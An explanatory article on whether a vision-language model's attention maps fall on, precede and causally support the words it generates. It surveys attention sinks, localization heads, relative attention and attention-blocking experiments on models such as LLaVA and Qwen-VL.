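# Whether a vision-language model's attention tracks and supports the words it generates

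## What is visual attention in these models, and what does it mean for it to support a word?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. As it writes, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each new word draws on each part of the image and of the text so far. When these weights are laid over the image as a heatmap, they are often concentrated on the thing the sentence describes. The model may have written "dog" because of the dog in the photograph, but the heatmap alone does not establish this. Researchers have therefore asked whether attention falls on the thing described, whether it does so before the model writes the word, and whether changing the attention changes the word.

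### From patches to words

Language models work on tokens, vectors that each stand for a word or a piece of a word, so a picture has to be converted into tokens before such a model can process it. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) describes the standard pipeline. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, and a learned projection layer then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's own tokens, producing image tokens. Qwen (2025) merges each 2×2 block of visual features into a single image token in Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 16-pixel patches for the smallest of these models, so each image token in that model covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and no map of attention over image tokens can be finer than those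 squares.

The image tokens then join the text tokens in one sequence. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) describes the order as image tokens, then the tokens of the user's question, then the tokens generated so far. The model processes the image and the question in one pass, called prompt reading or prefill. After that, each decoding step generates one token and adds it to the end of the sequence.

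A causal mask lets each token draw only on tokens that come before it, so an image token that precedes the question cannot use any information from the question. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) treats this restriction as a real handicap. If an image shows a dog, the vectors for the dog are the same whether the user asks about the dog or the weather, and they stay fixed while the model writes. How much the newest token draws on those vectors varies from word to word, so attention is the natural place to look for anything resembling gaze.

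Some models keep text and image separate instead. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the example of Flamingo, whose language model has separate cross-attention layers where text tokens attend only to visual tokens. Attention in these layers is not divided between image and text, so the image's share of attention, which is of much interest in the one-sequence design, is not a meaningful measure there.

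### The attention formula

Visual attention in these models comes from the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in all, according to *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), a study of the heads whose attention follows a model's description.

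For the token that it is updating, a head computes a query vector q. For every token j that the mask allows, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The match between query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum over i runs over all the tokens that the mask allows. The number αⱼ is the attention weight on token j. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights from one token in one head add up to 1, so more attention to the image means less to the text. The weights still add up to 1 when no token has useful information for the head, and much of the attention may then land on an attention sink, a token that receives high attention whatever the text is describing.

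A token's image attention mass is the sum of its weights over all image tokens. An attention map shows the same weights over the picture, each on its own patch. The mass can be small. In InternVL2-76B, a large open-weight VLM, Kaduri and colleagues averaged attention over heads and generated tokens for 80 images. They found that the tokens of the question, which was only a request to describe the image, made up under 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention.

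Some models have layers that don't produce such a map. According to *ReLoop-UME*, 18 of the 24 language-model layers in Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention, which takes less computation and has no softmax over individual tokens. Only the other six layers produce these maps.

### Raw and normalised maps

Suppose a model is about to write "dog", and consider two of its heads.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
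| Attention on the whole image (image attention mass) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Attention on the dog | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Dog's share of the attention on the image | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Head A puts much more raw attention weight on the dog than head B does, 0.15 against 0.02. Many analyses, however, first normalise the map by dividing every weight by the image attention mass, so that the map sums to 1. Head B then scores a perfect 1, although 98% of its attention is on text. Head A scores only 0.75, because a quarter of its image attention falls elsewhere in the picture.

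Gandikota and Bau chose raw weights for this reason. They asked a model about each panel of a six-panel comic strip in turn and scored every head by the attention it put on the panel in question. A head that put almost no attention on the image would score near zero on raw weights, but could still show a perfect pattern after normalisation. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, wanted a probability distribution over the image because they trained models to match a target map, so they normalised each head's map and then averaged over heads. For heads A and B, their procedure puts 0.875 of the attention on the dog. Summing the raw weights before normalising gives 0.17 out of 0.22, or about 0.77.

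Raw and normalised weights are both reasonable choices. Raw weights measure how much a step draws on the dog, and normalised weights measure how the attention that goes to the image is distributed within it. But a normalised map cannot show that a model is drawing much on the image. Raw and normalised weights look identical in a heatmap whose colours run from its own lowest value to its own highest, so such a heatmap cannot show this either.

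### What the weights leave out

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, and value vectors differ in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this product in BERT, an earlier language model, and found that separator marks received very large weights but added little to the output because their vectors were short. A small weight on a long vector can also contribute more than a large weight on a short one. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. If head B's vectors for the dog were 20 times as long as head A's, B would contribute more than A despite its smaller weight (0.40 against 0.15). That would be an extreme case,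 since the lengths within a typical BERT head varied by about a fifth either side of their average.

An image token may also carry information from outside its own patch, because the vision encoder lets patches exchange information before the language model receives them. The token at the dog's ear, for example, may carry something about the sofa. When Neo, Ong and colleagues removed an object's tokens from LLaVA, an early open-weight VLM, the model's accuracy at identifying the object fell by over 70% (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). This suggests that most of the information needed to identify an object stays near it. But Kim, Kang and colleagues found that only some of the tokens on the main object contributed to LLaVA's answer, and that a few background tokens also contributed (*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information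 Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025). It is less clear how much more mixing happens inside the language model. In the model that *Process then Retrieve* (2026) examines, image tokens hardly change from layer to layer. If that holds widely, most of the mixing happens in the encoder, before the language model computes any of the attention weights that researchers usually map.

Some models feed the image into the language model more than once. Qwen3-VL adds visual features again at its first three language-model layers, a technique taken from an earlier model, DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the altered version to only some of the entry points. In the original DeepStack, 63% of answers about the object's colour changed when the later entries received the new colour, and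 5% when the first entry did. In two Qwen3-VL models, the first entry determined the answer and altering the later ones changed no answers. An attention map shows at most which position in the image a head drew on, not which entry point supplied the content.

Image content can also reach a word through the text. The question's tokens attend to the image while the model reads the prompt, and a later word can pick up image content from them without attending to the image itself. Kaduri and colleagues tested this with attention blocking, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. When they blocked attention from every generated token to the image tokens, InternVL2-76B still named prominent objects in the scene. Its descriptions scored 0.4 against the originals on F1, which measures the overlap between two lists of objects on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead blocked attention from the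 question's tokens to the image, the score fell to zero.

How much a model uses this route seems to depend on the task. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B image tokens from one picture and text tokens carrying what the model had computed from another. When asked which object the picture showed, the model gave answers that followed the image tokens in 100% of synthetic cases and 97% of natural photographs. This agrees with Kim and colleagues, who saw no significant flow of image content into the question when LLaVA had to name the main object. When asked how two objects were positioned relative to each other, Qwen3-VL-4B gave answers that followed the text tokens, in 98% and 91% of cases respectively. So weak attention to the image at the word "left" in "the cup is left of the plate" is poor evidence that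 the image did not influence the word.

Attention heads do other jobs besides reading the right region. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared its own sets of heads, found by intervention, with the published ranking of gaze heads. The top 100 in that ranking included 23 of the 32 heads that read the region about to be described, but only 4 of the 16 that relay information onwards and none of the 16 that govern the language of the answer.

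### Four claims about one heatmap

A heatmap that highlights the dog at the word "dog" can seem to be evidence for four different claims. The first is that attention tracks the text, meaning that it falls on the region the text describes. This is a correlation, which researchers can measure by comparing the map with an outline of the object. The second is that attention supports the text, meaning that the text would differ if someone changed the attention or the image region it falls on. This is a causal claim, and testing it requires an intervention, such as blocking or redirecting the attention or covering part of the image (occlusion). The third is that the text is true of the image, which one can check by looking at the image alone. The fourth is that the map looks right to people because it matches where they would have looked.

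Research on explanations calls an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights can be faithful explanations at all, and whether human judgement or human gaze is the right standard for evaluating them.

An invented example shows that where attention falls and whether a word depends on it are separate questions. A photograph shows a dog on a tennis court with an orange ball beside it and a strip of sky above. The model writes: "A dog lies next to a yellow ball on a tennis court." At "yellow", the attention on the image falls on the ball. A researcher blocks that attention, and in a second run paints the ball out of the photograph. Both times the model still writes "yellow ball", presumably because balls on tennis courts are usually yellow.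 At "court", the attention falls on a patch of sky, where the vision encoder has stored a summary of the whole scene. When the researcher blocks that attention, the model writes "lawn" instead.

| | "yellow" | "court" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention tracks the text | yes | no |
| Attention supports the text | no | yes |
| The text is true of the image | no | yes |
| The map looks right to people | yes | no |

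The answer in the support row can depend on how the researcher intervenes. If the researcher had painted over the sky instead of blocking attention to it, the model might well have kept "court", since the lines of the court would still be visible and the encoder could store its summary elsewhere. A "no" in that row means the model did not need that attention to produce the word, but it may still have used it in the undisturbed run. Salazar and colleagues found that when they cut the direct route from image to answer, models could use the route through the text instead and maintain their performance.

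Most of these tests require access to the model's internals. Gandikota and Bau ran Qwen3-VL in a mode that exposes every attention weight, then edited the weights as the model generated text. Users of a closed model see only its replies, so Esmaeilkhani and Latecki show attention maps for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL but compare GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on their answers alone. Researchers can still test a closed model by covering part of the image, such as a ball, and checking whether the sentence changes. This tests whether the text depends on that part of the image, but not which attention heads used that part or when.

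## Does attention fall on the object being named?

To test whether attention falls on the object being named, a researcher needs a picture with its objects outlined, a sentence that names one of them, and the model's attention weights at the word for that object.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) introduced a captioning model that computed new attention weights over a grid of image features for each word it wrote. Shown as heatmaps, many of these weights highlighted the object being named, such as a frisbee when the model wrote "frisbee". That model had only one map per word, whereas today's VLMs have one per attention head for each word, so researchers have to choose which maps to examine, and their answer depends heavily on that choice.

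### How the test works

The test could use either of two sets of attention weights for a word the model has written, such as "dog". The first set comes from the decoding step that produces "dog" and belongs to the token before it, which is the newest in the sequence at that point. The second set belongs to the token for "dog" itself and comes one step later, when the model computes the next token.

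The researcher then picks a layer and a head, or averages over several, lays the weights on the image tokens out as a grid, and compares the grid with an annotator's box or a mask that follows the object's outline. Three scores are common. The pointing game counts a hit if the point with the highest weight lies on the object, and the score is the share of examples that are hits. Attention mass inside the box is the share of the image attention that falls within the box. For intersection over union (IoU), the researcher first applies a threshold so that each patch is either highlighted or not, then divides the area where the highlighted patches and the object overlap by the total area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

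This invented attention map has 100 image patches, with weights normalised to sum to 1. The box around the dog covers 30 patches.

| Patches | Attention on each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 inside the box | 0.019 | 0.38 |
| 10 inside the box | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a corner of the image | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 19 others outside the box | 0.0105 | 0.20 |
| 50 others outside the box | 0.004 | 0.20 |

The box holds 45% of the attention but covers 30% of the image, so the lift over uniform attention is only 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) makes a similar correction by dividing the attention inside and outside the object by the size of each region and comparing the two densities. Here the density is 1.5 inside and 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79 outside, so a patch in the dog's box gets, on average, 1.9 times as much attention as a patch outside it. The same map fails the pointing game because its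 brightest patch is in the corner. Thresholding at the average weight of 0.01 highlights 20 patches inside the box and 20 outside it, which gives an IoU of 20 / 50 = 0.40.

Lift is hard to compare between large and small objects because its maximum depends on the size of the box. It cannot exceed 3.3 for this box but could reach 100 for a box covering 1% of the image. Uniform attention is also a weak baseline. People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a map that was always bright there would beat uniform attention without following the text. A stricter control compares the map at "dog" with the map at some other word in the same sentence. Position matters in medical images too, and an audit of attention maps on chest X-rays included spatial controls.

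### A few heads find the object

The simplest attention map averages over all heads, but it is often poor. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that the average map in LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy, while a few individual heads consistently highlighted the right object. They called these localization heads and devised a rule for finding them.

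The rule uses 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs in which people have described one object with a short phrase and annotators have outlined it. For each example the researchers took every head's attention from the last token of the phrase, leaving out the first two layers. They kept only heads with enough image attention mass, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then measured how scattered each remaining map was. After highlighting every patch above the map's average, they grouped touching patches into clusters and computed the spatial entropy

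H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is cluster i's share of the highlighted patches. If twelve highlighted patches form one cluster, H is 0. If they form four clusters of three, H is log 4, or about 1.39. In each example, the ten heads with the lowest entropy got a point, and the heads with the most points over the 1,000 examples were the localization heads.

When Kang and colleagues later compared the maps with the outlines, the maps from higher-ranked heads tended to overlap more with the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in the models they checked. This result is more convincing because the rule doesn't use the outlines.

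Three attention heads were enough to locate objects well. The researchers smoothed the three heads' attention maps, added them up, applied a threshold and drew a box around what remained. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, this gave a correct box (an IoU of at least 0.5) for 87.2% of the descriptions in RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-13B and Ferret-13B, two VLMs trained to write out box coordinates, scored 87.8% and 89.5%. The best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%. To get exact outlines, the researchers passed the box to a separate segmentation model. This scored 76.1, against 73.4 for LISA-13B, a VLM trained to outline objects.

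The scores depended mostly on which heads were chosen. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, selecting heads by image attention mass alone cut the box score from 87.2% to 23.9%, and selecting by entropy alone cut it to 31.3%. Picking the best-looking heads separately for each picture gave 67.4%, presumably because a compact cluster in a single map may have nothing to do with the phrase. Using more heads also lowered the outline score, which averaged 67.1 over ten models with three heads and 58.9 with five. Given that drop from two extra heads, it is unsurprising that an average over all heads is hard to interpret.

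These results show that some heads can locate an object a person has described. The weights came from the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they do not show that attention follows the model's own sentence. The gaze heads of Gandikota and Bau, which follow a description as the model writes it, are closer evidence for that claim. Finding three heads that locate the object well also does not show that a model's attention in general is on the object.

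### Patches that are always bright

Many maps have bright patches in places unrelated to the word. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also found the localization heads, saw the same irrelevant patches light up in LLaVA-1.5-7B whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These patches are attention sinks. In this model, a token's vector has thousands of entries, and in a sink token at least one of two particular entries is extremely large. The same two entries are extremely large in the marker that opens the text, a well-known sink in language models. The researchers classed a token as a sink if the larger of the two entries was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. They report that removing the visual sinks had no significant effect on the model's performance.

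The corner patch in the invented map could be such a sink. Without it, the dog's box holds 0.45 of the remaining 0.85, or 53%, and the lift rises from 1.5 to about 1.75. The pointing game changes from a miss to a hit, while the IoU hardly changes. With some scores, then, one patch out of 100 can decide whether a map passes the test.

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of sinks by division, without identifying each sink. They ran the model twice on the same picture, once with the real question and once with a request for a general description, then divided the first attention map by the second, patch by patch, to get relative attention. A sink with a weight of 0.15 in both runs has a relative attention of 1. A patch on the dog that goes from 0.004 under the general request to 0.012 under a question about the dog has a relative attention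 of 3.

Zhang and colleagues then added up the relative attention inside the correct box and divided it by the average for all boxes of the same size in the picture. They tested four open-weight VLMs on 4,370 questions about text in photographs, averaging attention over heads. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of every model. So attention averaged over heads can still help indicate the correct region once the parts that don't depend on the question are removed. As in the localization-head study, though, they measured attention before the model generated the first word of the answer.

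Other papers also use relative attention. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) applies it to medical VLMs, and *HumaniBench* (2025) uses it to examine how models locate people in photographs. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which covers satellite and aerial images, adds a small constant to the denominator. A constant like this is useful because, without it, a blank patch whose attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 gets a value of 3, although it receives almost no attention. Division can also hide attention to the named object. A general description of a dog photograph will probably mention the dog, so the second run may already have high attention on it. Dividing by that attention removes part of the signal, because relative attention measures what the question adds, which is not quite the same as where attention falls.

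### Words already written

Text can also distort a map. A model writes "fork" after processing the prompt and its own earlier output. If that text includes "plate", the map for "fork" may highlight the plate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this interference in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*.

Their maps do not use attention weights. To choose a word, a VLM compares its final vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues made the same comparison for the image tokens, so that a patch is bright at "fork" if its own final vector resembles the stored vector for "fork". Call this map A. They then estimated the interference E as a weighted average of the maps for all earlier words, in which words more closely related to "fork" count for more (an earlier "fork" counts for nothing). The corrected map is

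max(0, filter(A − s·E))

where the number s makes s·E match A as closely as possible, and the filter smooths out isolated bright patches. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) has since applied the method to descriptions of art.

With Qwen2-VL-2B on 5,000 captioned photographs, the corrected maps had an average IoU of 27.4% with the objects named in the captions, compared with 21.2% for the uncorrected maps and 8.2% for ordinary attention maps. The subtraction alone raised the overlap only to 22.4%. It helped more with words like "is" and "the", which name nothing visible and should leave the map dark. For those words, it raised the share of the map that stayed dark from 52% to 69%.

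Li and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure whether a map looks right to people. They rejected tests that cover part of the image because the model may then write a different sentence, with no "fork" to compare. But their scores would reward some errors in the subtraction. If the model wrote "fork" partly because it had recognised a plate, the corrected map hides that real influence. A patch that resembles "fork" is also not necessarily one the model read from when it wrote the word.

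In *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) put the target's name in the prompt and measured attention from there, rather than from text the model generated. In one of their examples, the token activation map for a duck's neck highlighted the wing, which they attributed to the preceding words. Their method, PV-TAM, averages the attention from the target's name over the heads of the last layer. Structural tokens, the markers that separate the image from the text, draw attention to patches unrelated to the target, so PV-TAM also averages the maps of the two markers next to the target word and subtracts the result from the word's own map.

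The results are mixed, although the summary describes them as "consistent gains". On a dataset of object parts, such as bicycle seats and car mirrors, 9.7% of Qwen2-VL-7B's PV-TAM map fell inside the named part, against 8.3% of its token activation map. PV-TAM also scored higher on two other models but lower on two more, including Qwen2-VL-2B (4.9% against 8.1%). These percentages aren't corrected for the size of the part, so 9.7% could be far above chance for something as small as a car's side mirror.

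Chen and colleagues also removed one component at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Share of the map inside the target | Object parts | Whole objects (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PV-TAM | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Target word in the answer instead of the prompt | 8.4% | 5.8% |
| No subtraction of the markers' maps | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Moving the word to the prompt helped with whole objects but not with parts. Subtracting the markers' maps helped more, and with both. For this model at least, structural tokens seem to interfere more than earlier words do.

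It is also debatable whether the effect of earlier words is a nuisance. If writing "plate" changes where attention goes when the model writes "fork", a map that shows this change is accurate. A map taken from the prompt may locate the object better, but it doesn't show where attention goes during writing, since the model did not write the word being tested.

### Different choices, different verdicts

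The most negative result comes from Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (WACV 2026), who report that answer tokens in the final layers give little or no attention to the image tokens most relevant to the question. Their main test uses synthetic images in which a red and a blue line cross up to five times, with a question about how often the lines touch. They divided the last answer token's average attention to patches containing a crossing by its average attention to all image patches. The ratio was below 1 in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, meaning that crossings got less attention than the average patch, and ordinary fine-tuning on the task did not raise it above 1.

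They then added a term to the training objective that penalises each layer when its attention differs from a target map centred on the crossings. This raised the ratio above 1. Accuracy also rose, from 49.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 55.7% in LLaVA-1.5, and from 62.6% to 70.2% in Qwen2.5-VL. The gain suggests that attention to the crossings is useful but doesn't prove it, because the extra training also changed other things in the models, including the image tokens' vectors.

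Three heads can find almost any object in a photograph, yet attention missed the crossings. The task may partly explain this. A reply of "three" does not name an object, and the two models may not have found the crossings, since before fine-tuning they were right only 27.9% and 47.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The measurement also matters, because Esmaeilkhani and Latecki averaged over heads and did not correct for sinks, which inflate the average that the crossings are compared with. If five of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches were sinks and took half of the image attention, a crossing could get 1.8 times as much attention as an ordinary patch and still score only 0.9.

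Network depth is another possible reason. *ConFoThinking* (2026) examined cases where a VLM wrote the wrong coordinates for an object. In the middle layers, attention was higher on the true object than on the box the model wrote, but it drifted in the late layers. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) also found the signal in the middle layers, this time in documents, with the model's answer tokens putting 14% to 17% of their image attention inside the box that contained the evidence.

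| | Source of the map | Heads and layers | Correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Last token of a person's phrase | Three chosen heads | None | Correct box for 87.2% of phrases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token that opens the answer | All heads, layer by layer | Division by a general request | Above average in most layers |
| Li and colleagues, attention baseline | Nouns the model wrote | Attention weights | None | IoU of 8.2% |
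| Esmaeilkhani and Latecki | Last token of the answer | All heads | None | Below average |

No two rows use the same combination of token, heads and correction, so the table cannot show which choice matters most. The results suggest that raw averages over many heads understate what a VLM can locate. Choosing particular heads can overstate it, because with more than a thousand to pick from, some will match the object in any one picture by luck. A heatmap from the best of them is weak evidence unless the researcher fixed the choice on other pictures first, as Kang and colleagues did with RefCOCO's training images. On present evidence, attention in a few heads does fall on the object, most clearly when a person has named it in the prompt. The evidence is thinner for objects that the model names itself, and "the model's attention" as a whole is too coarse a category to support a conclusion either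 way.

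## Does attention reach the object before the word appears?

At each decoding step, the model computes its attention weights before it selects a token, so in one sense the attention that produces "dog" always precedes the word, however the weights are distributed.

Attention could reach the dog in the image before the word "dog" in three ways that would be informative. It could settle on the dog several decoding steps early, while the model is still writing other words. It could do so even earlier, while the model is reading the prompt. Or, within a single step, it could reach the dog in an earlier layer than the one where the model's internal state first points to the word "dog".

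### A lag test

Suppose a model writes "a boy and a dog on grass", and a researcher records how much attention one head puts on the dog in the image at each of six steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Token produced | boy | and | a | dog | on | grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the dog | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The researcher adds a second row with a 1 under "dog" and a 0 everywhere else, and computes the correlation between the two rows, which is 0.31. Moving the 1 one step earlier, under "a", raises the correlation to 0.84. The correlation is −0.10 with the 1 two steps before "dog" and −0.21 with it one step after. Attention therefore appears to lead the word by one step. For a single mention, this is already visible in the table, but a peak at the same lag across hundreds of captions would be unlikely to occur by chance.

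An indexing error can produce the same peak. The model computes the attention it uses to generate "dog" at the position of that step's input token, "a". If the researcher had labelled the columns by input token, the 0.14 under "a" would come from the step that generated "dog", and there would be no lead.

Timing a long word by its last token causes a similar problem. Suppose the model writes "dachshund" as three tokens and attention to the dog peaks at the first, because the other two follow almost automatically. Attention would then appear to lead the word by two steps.

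Neighbouring words are harder to control for. In "a brown dog", attention on the dog at "brown" may support "brown" itself rather than the upcoming "dog". Even an article can depend on the picture, since "an" fits "apple" but not "pear". A fair test would use mentions where the preceding words carry no information about the object. It would also compare attention on the dog just before "dog" with attention on the dog just before some other noun.

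No published study appears to have run this test on a VLM's attention. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports heads that attend to the region about to be described, which hints that attention reaches an object before its word appears. But most of the direct evidence on timing concerns how much attention the whole image gets at each word.

### Image attention word by word

Researchers were already asking when a model needs the image before today's VLMs existed. The captioning model in *Show, Attend and Tell* attended to the picture even for words like "of", which correspond to nothing in it. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, gave a captioning model an alternative. They added a "visual sentinel", a vector drawn from the model's memory of what it had already processed, and let it compete with the image regions for attention. If β is the sentinel's share, the model predicts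 the next word using

β · (sentinel) + (1 − β) · (weighted average of the image regions)

so 1 − β plays the role of image attention mass. When the model wrote "A white bird perched on top of a red stop sign", it relied more on the image for "white", "bird", "red" and "stop", and more on the sentinel for "top", "of" and "sign". After "a red stop", the word "sign" is easy to guess without looking. Adding the sentinel also improved the captions. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote, rose from 1.029 to 1.085.

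Today's VLMs have no sentinel, but in the one-sequence design the image's share of attention can rise and fall in much the same way. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) measured these changes in four open-weight models, two each from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families.

The main task, Fruit-Math, pairs a photograph of fruit with an arithmetic puzzle in text. The model has to follow a fixed format, naming the fruit in one sentence and answering the puzzle in the next. The photograph and the puzzle are unrelated, so it is clear which input each answer needs. The dataset has 938 photographs of 11 kinds of fruit.

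The models' replies varied in length and wording, so the researchers used Gemini to tag each token with its role, such as the lead-up to the fruit name, the fruit name itself, or the handover to the puzzle. At every step, they added up the attention on each part of the input, including the image, and averaged it over all layers and heads. They then subtracted that part's average over all steps and examples to remove attention that is always there. In one reply from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, the first token of the prompt received about 0.3 of the attention throughout, although blocking attention to that token did not lower accuracy.

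In all four models, image attention peaked at the fruit name. The image's share of all attention was higher there than during the words leading up to the name, by between 0.030 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 0.063 (LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B). Attention to the puzzle peaked at the numerical answer. When the researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision-7B to solve the puzzle first and name the fruit second, the two peaks swapped places, so a general decline in image attention over a reply can't explain the result. When the same model answered two questions about a chart, it attended to the image twice, once at each answer.

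These measurements don't clearly show attention reaching the object before the word appears. Image attention was low to moderate while the models wrote "The fruit in the image is", and it peaked at the step that produced the fruit's name. It stayed high for the next step, when the model took that name as input and produced the following token. The indexing error could easily occur here, because labelling these two steps by input token would put them under "is" and "strawberry", making the peak seem to begin a word early. The study measured attention to the whole photograph, so it doesn't show whether the models were attending to the fruit or to the table underneath it.

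### What happens when the image is blocked at one word

Gupta and colleagues then used attention blocking to test whether the peak mattered. In what they call lazy blocking, they cut only the newest token's attention to the image, so image content can still reach that token through earlier text tokens. In total blocking, they cut off those tokens as well, so no image content reaches the newest token. The table gives the percentage of replies with the right fruit.

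| | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, during the words before it | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking access to the image at the fruit name cut accuracy by 19 to 59 points, while blocking it during the preceding words did not reduce accuracy. The models therefore did not need access to the image earlier, as long as they had it when they wrote the name.

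The small gains in the last row probably don't mean much. In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention to the instruction just after the fruit sentence. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's fruit accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.7%, even though the model had already written the name. A difference of about six points can evidently come from the scoring or something else in the set-up.

However, early reading does seem to contribute something. In both 7B models, accuracy was about 18 points higher under lazy blocking than under total blocking. Lazy blocking differs only in leaving earlier text tokens with access to the image, so those tokens must have carried information about the fruit. In LLaVA-OneVision, the image comes first, so all the tokens of the puzzle and the instruction could have picked up that information. In Qwen2.5-VL, the image comes after the question, so only a few markers and the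 earlier words of the reply could have done so. The two smaller models do not show the same gap. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B even did worse under lazy blocking, because it more often answered that there was no fruit or named something from the puzzle.

Accuracy didn't fall to zero under total blocking, partly because the models guessed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for 103 of the 148 grapefruit, and it got most of the real bananas right the same way. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B often took a noun from the puzzle and said that the fruit in the image was money, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B often replied that the question was not applicable. The block also lasted only one step, so a model could correct itself afterwards. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote that the fruit was "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", and the automatic scorer counted answers like this as correct.

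The researchers also tried increasing attention, using photographs with captions that get a spatial relation wrong, such as one that puts a horse in front of a truck when the horse is behind it. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had to state the relation in the image and then the relation in the caption, and it attended mostly to the text at both points. At the first token of the image relation, the researchers multiplied the model's attention weights on the image by 50 and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. By their figures, this raises the image's share from about 8% to about 80%. They boosted the caption in the same way at the first token of the caption relation.

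The share of replies with both relations right rose from 21.3% to 49.8%. Boosting the image at every step instead cut it to 8.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already had its peaks in the right places, and its score rose only from 50.7% to 53.4%, but constant boosting cut it to 16.1%. The timing of image attention affects what these models write. The fixed reply format makes the timing easy to get right, though, because the researchers can tell from it when each relation is due, a cue they would not have in free description.

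### Found while reading, lost while writing

The localization heads of Kang and colleagues find a named object during prompt reading, but a model may not use what it has found.

In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, Du, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in video. They gave models a video and a description of an event, and asked for the event's start and end times. The score, mIoU, is the average IoU between the model's time interval and the true one.

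To find the heads that matter for this task, they blocked attention from the question's tokens to the video in one head at a time, and kept the five heads that lowered the score most when blocked. In one example, Qwen3-VL had to find when a woman organises a pair of wired earphones. While the model read the question, attention peaked at the correct interval, 35 to 38 seconds. While it wrote the answer, attention moved to a similar-looking scene at around 58 to 64 seconds, and the model gave that interval as its answer.

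For a broader test, the researchers converted the model's attention while reading the prompt into an interval for each question. They counted an answer as a failure if its overlap with the true interval was below 0.3. On the QVHighlights benchmark, the attention interval contained more than 95% of the event in 98% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. These cases made up a quarter of all the questions.

The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the attention intervals covered 57% of the video on average. An interval of that length placed at random would contain a short event more than half the time. The researchers made the intervals long to avoid cutting off part of the event. When used directly as answers, the intervals scored 51.7, well below the 59.4 the model scored by writing out the times. So "know when" is a strong description of a signal that rules out 43% of the video on average.

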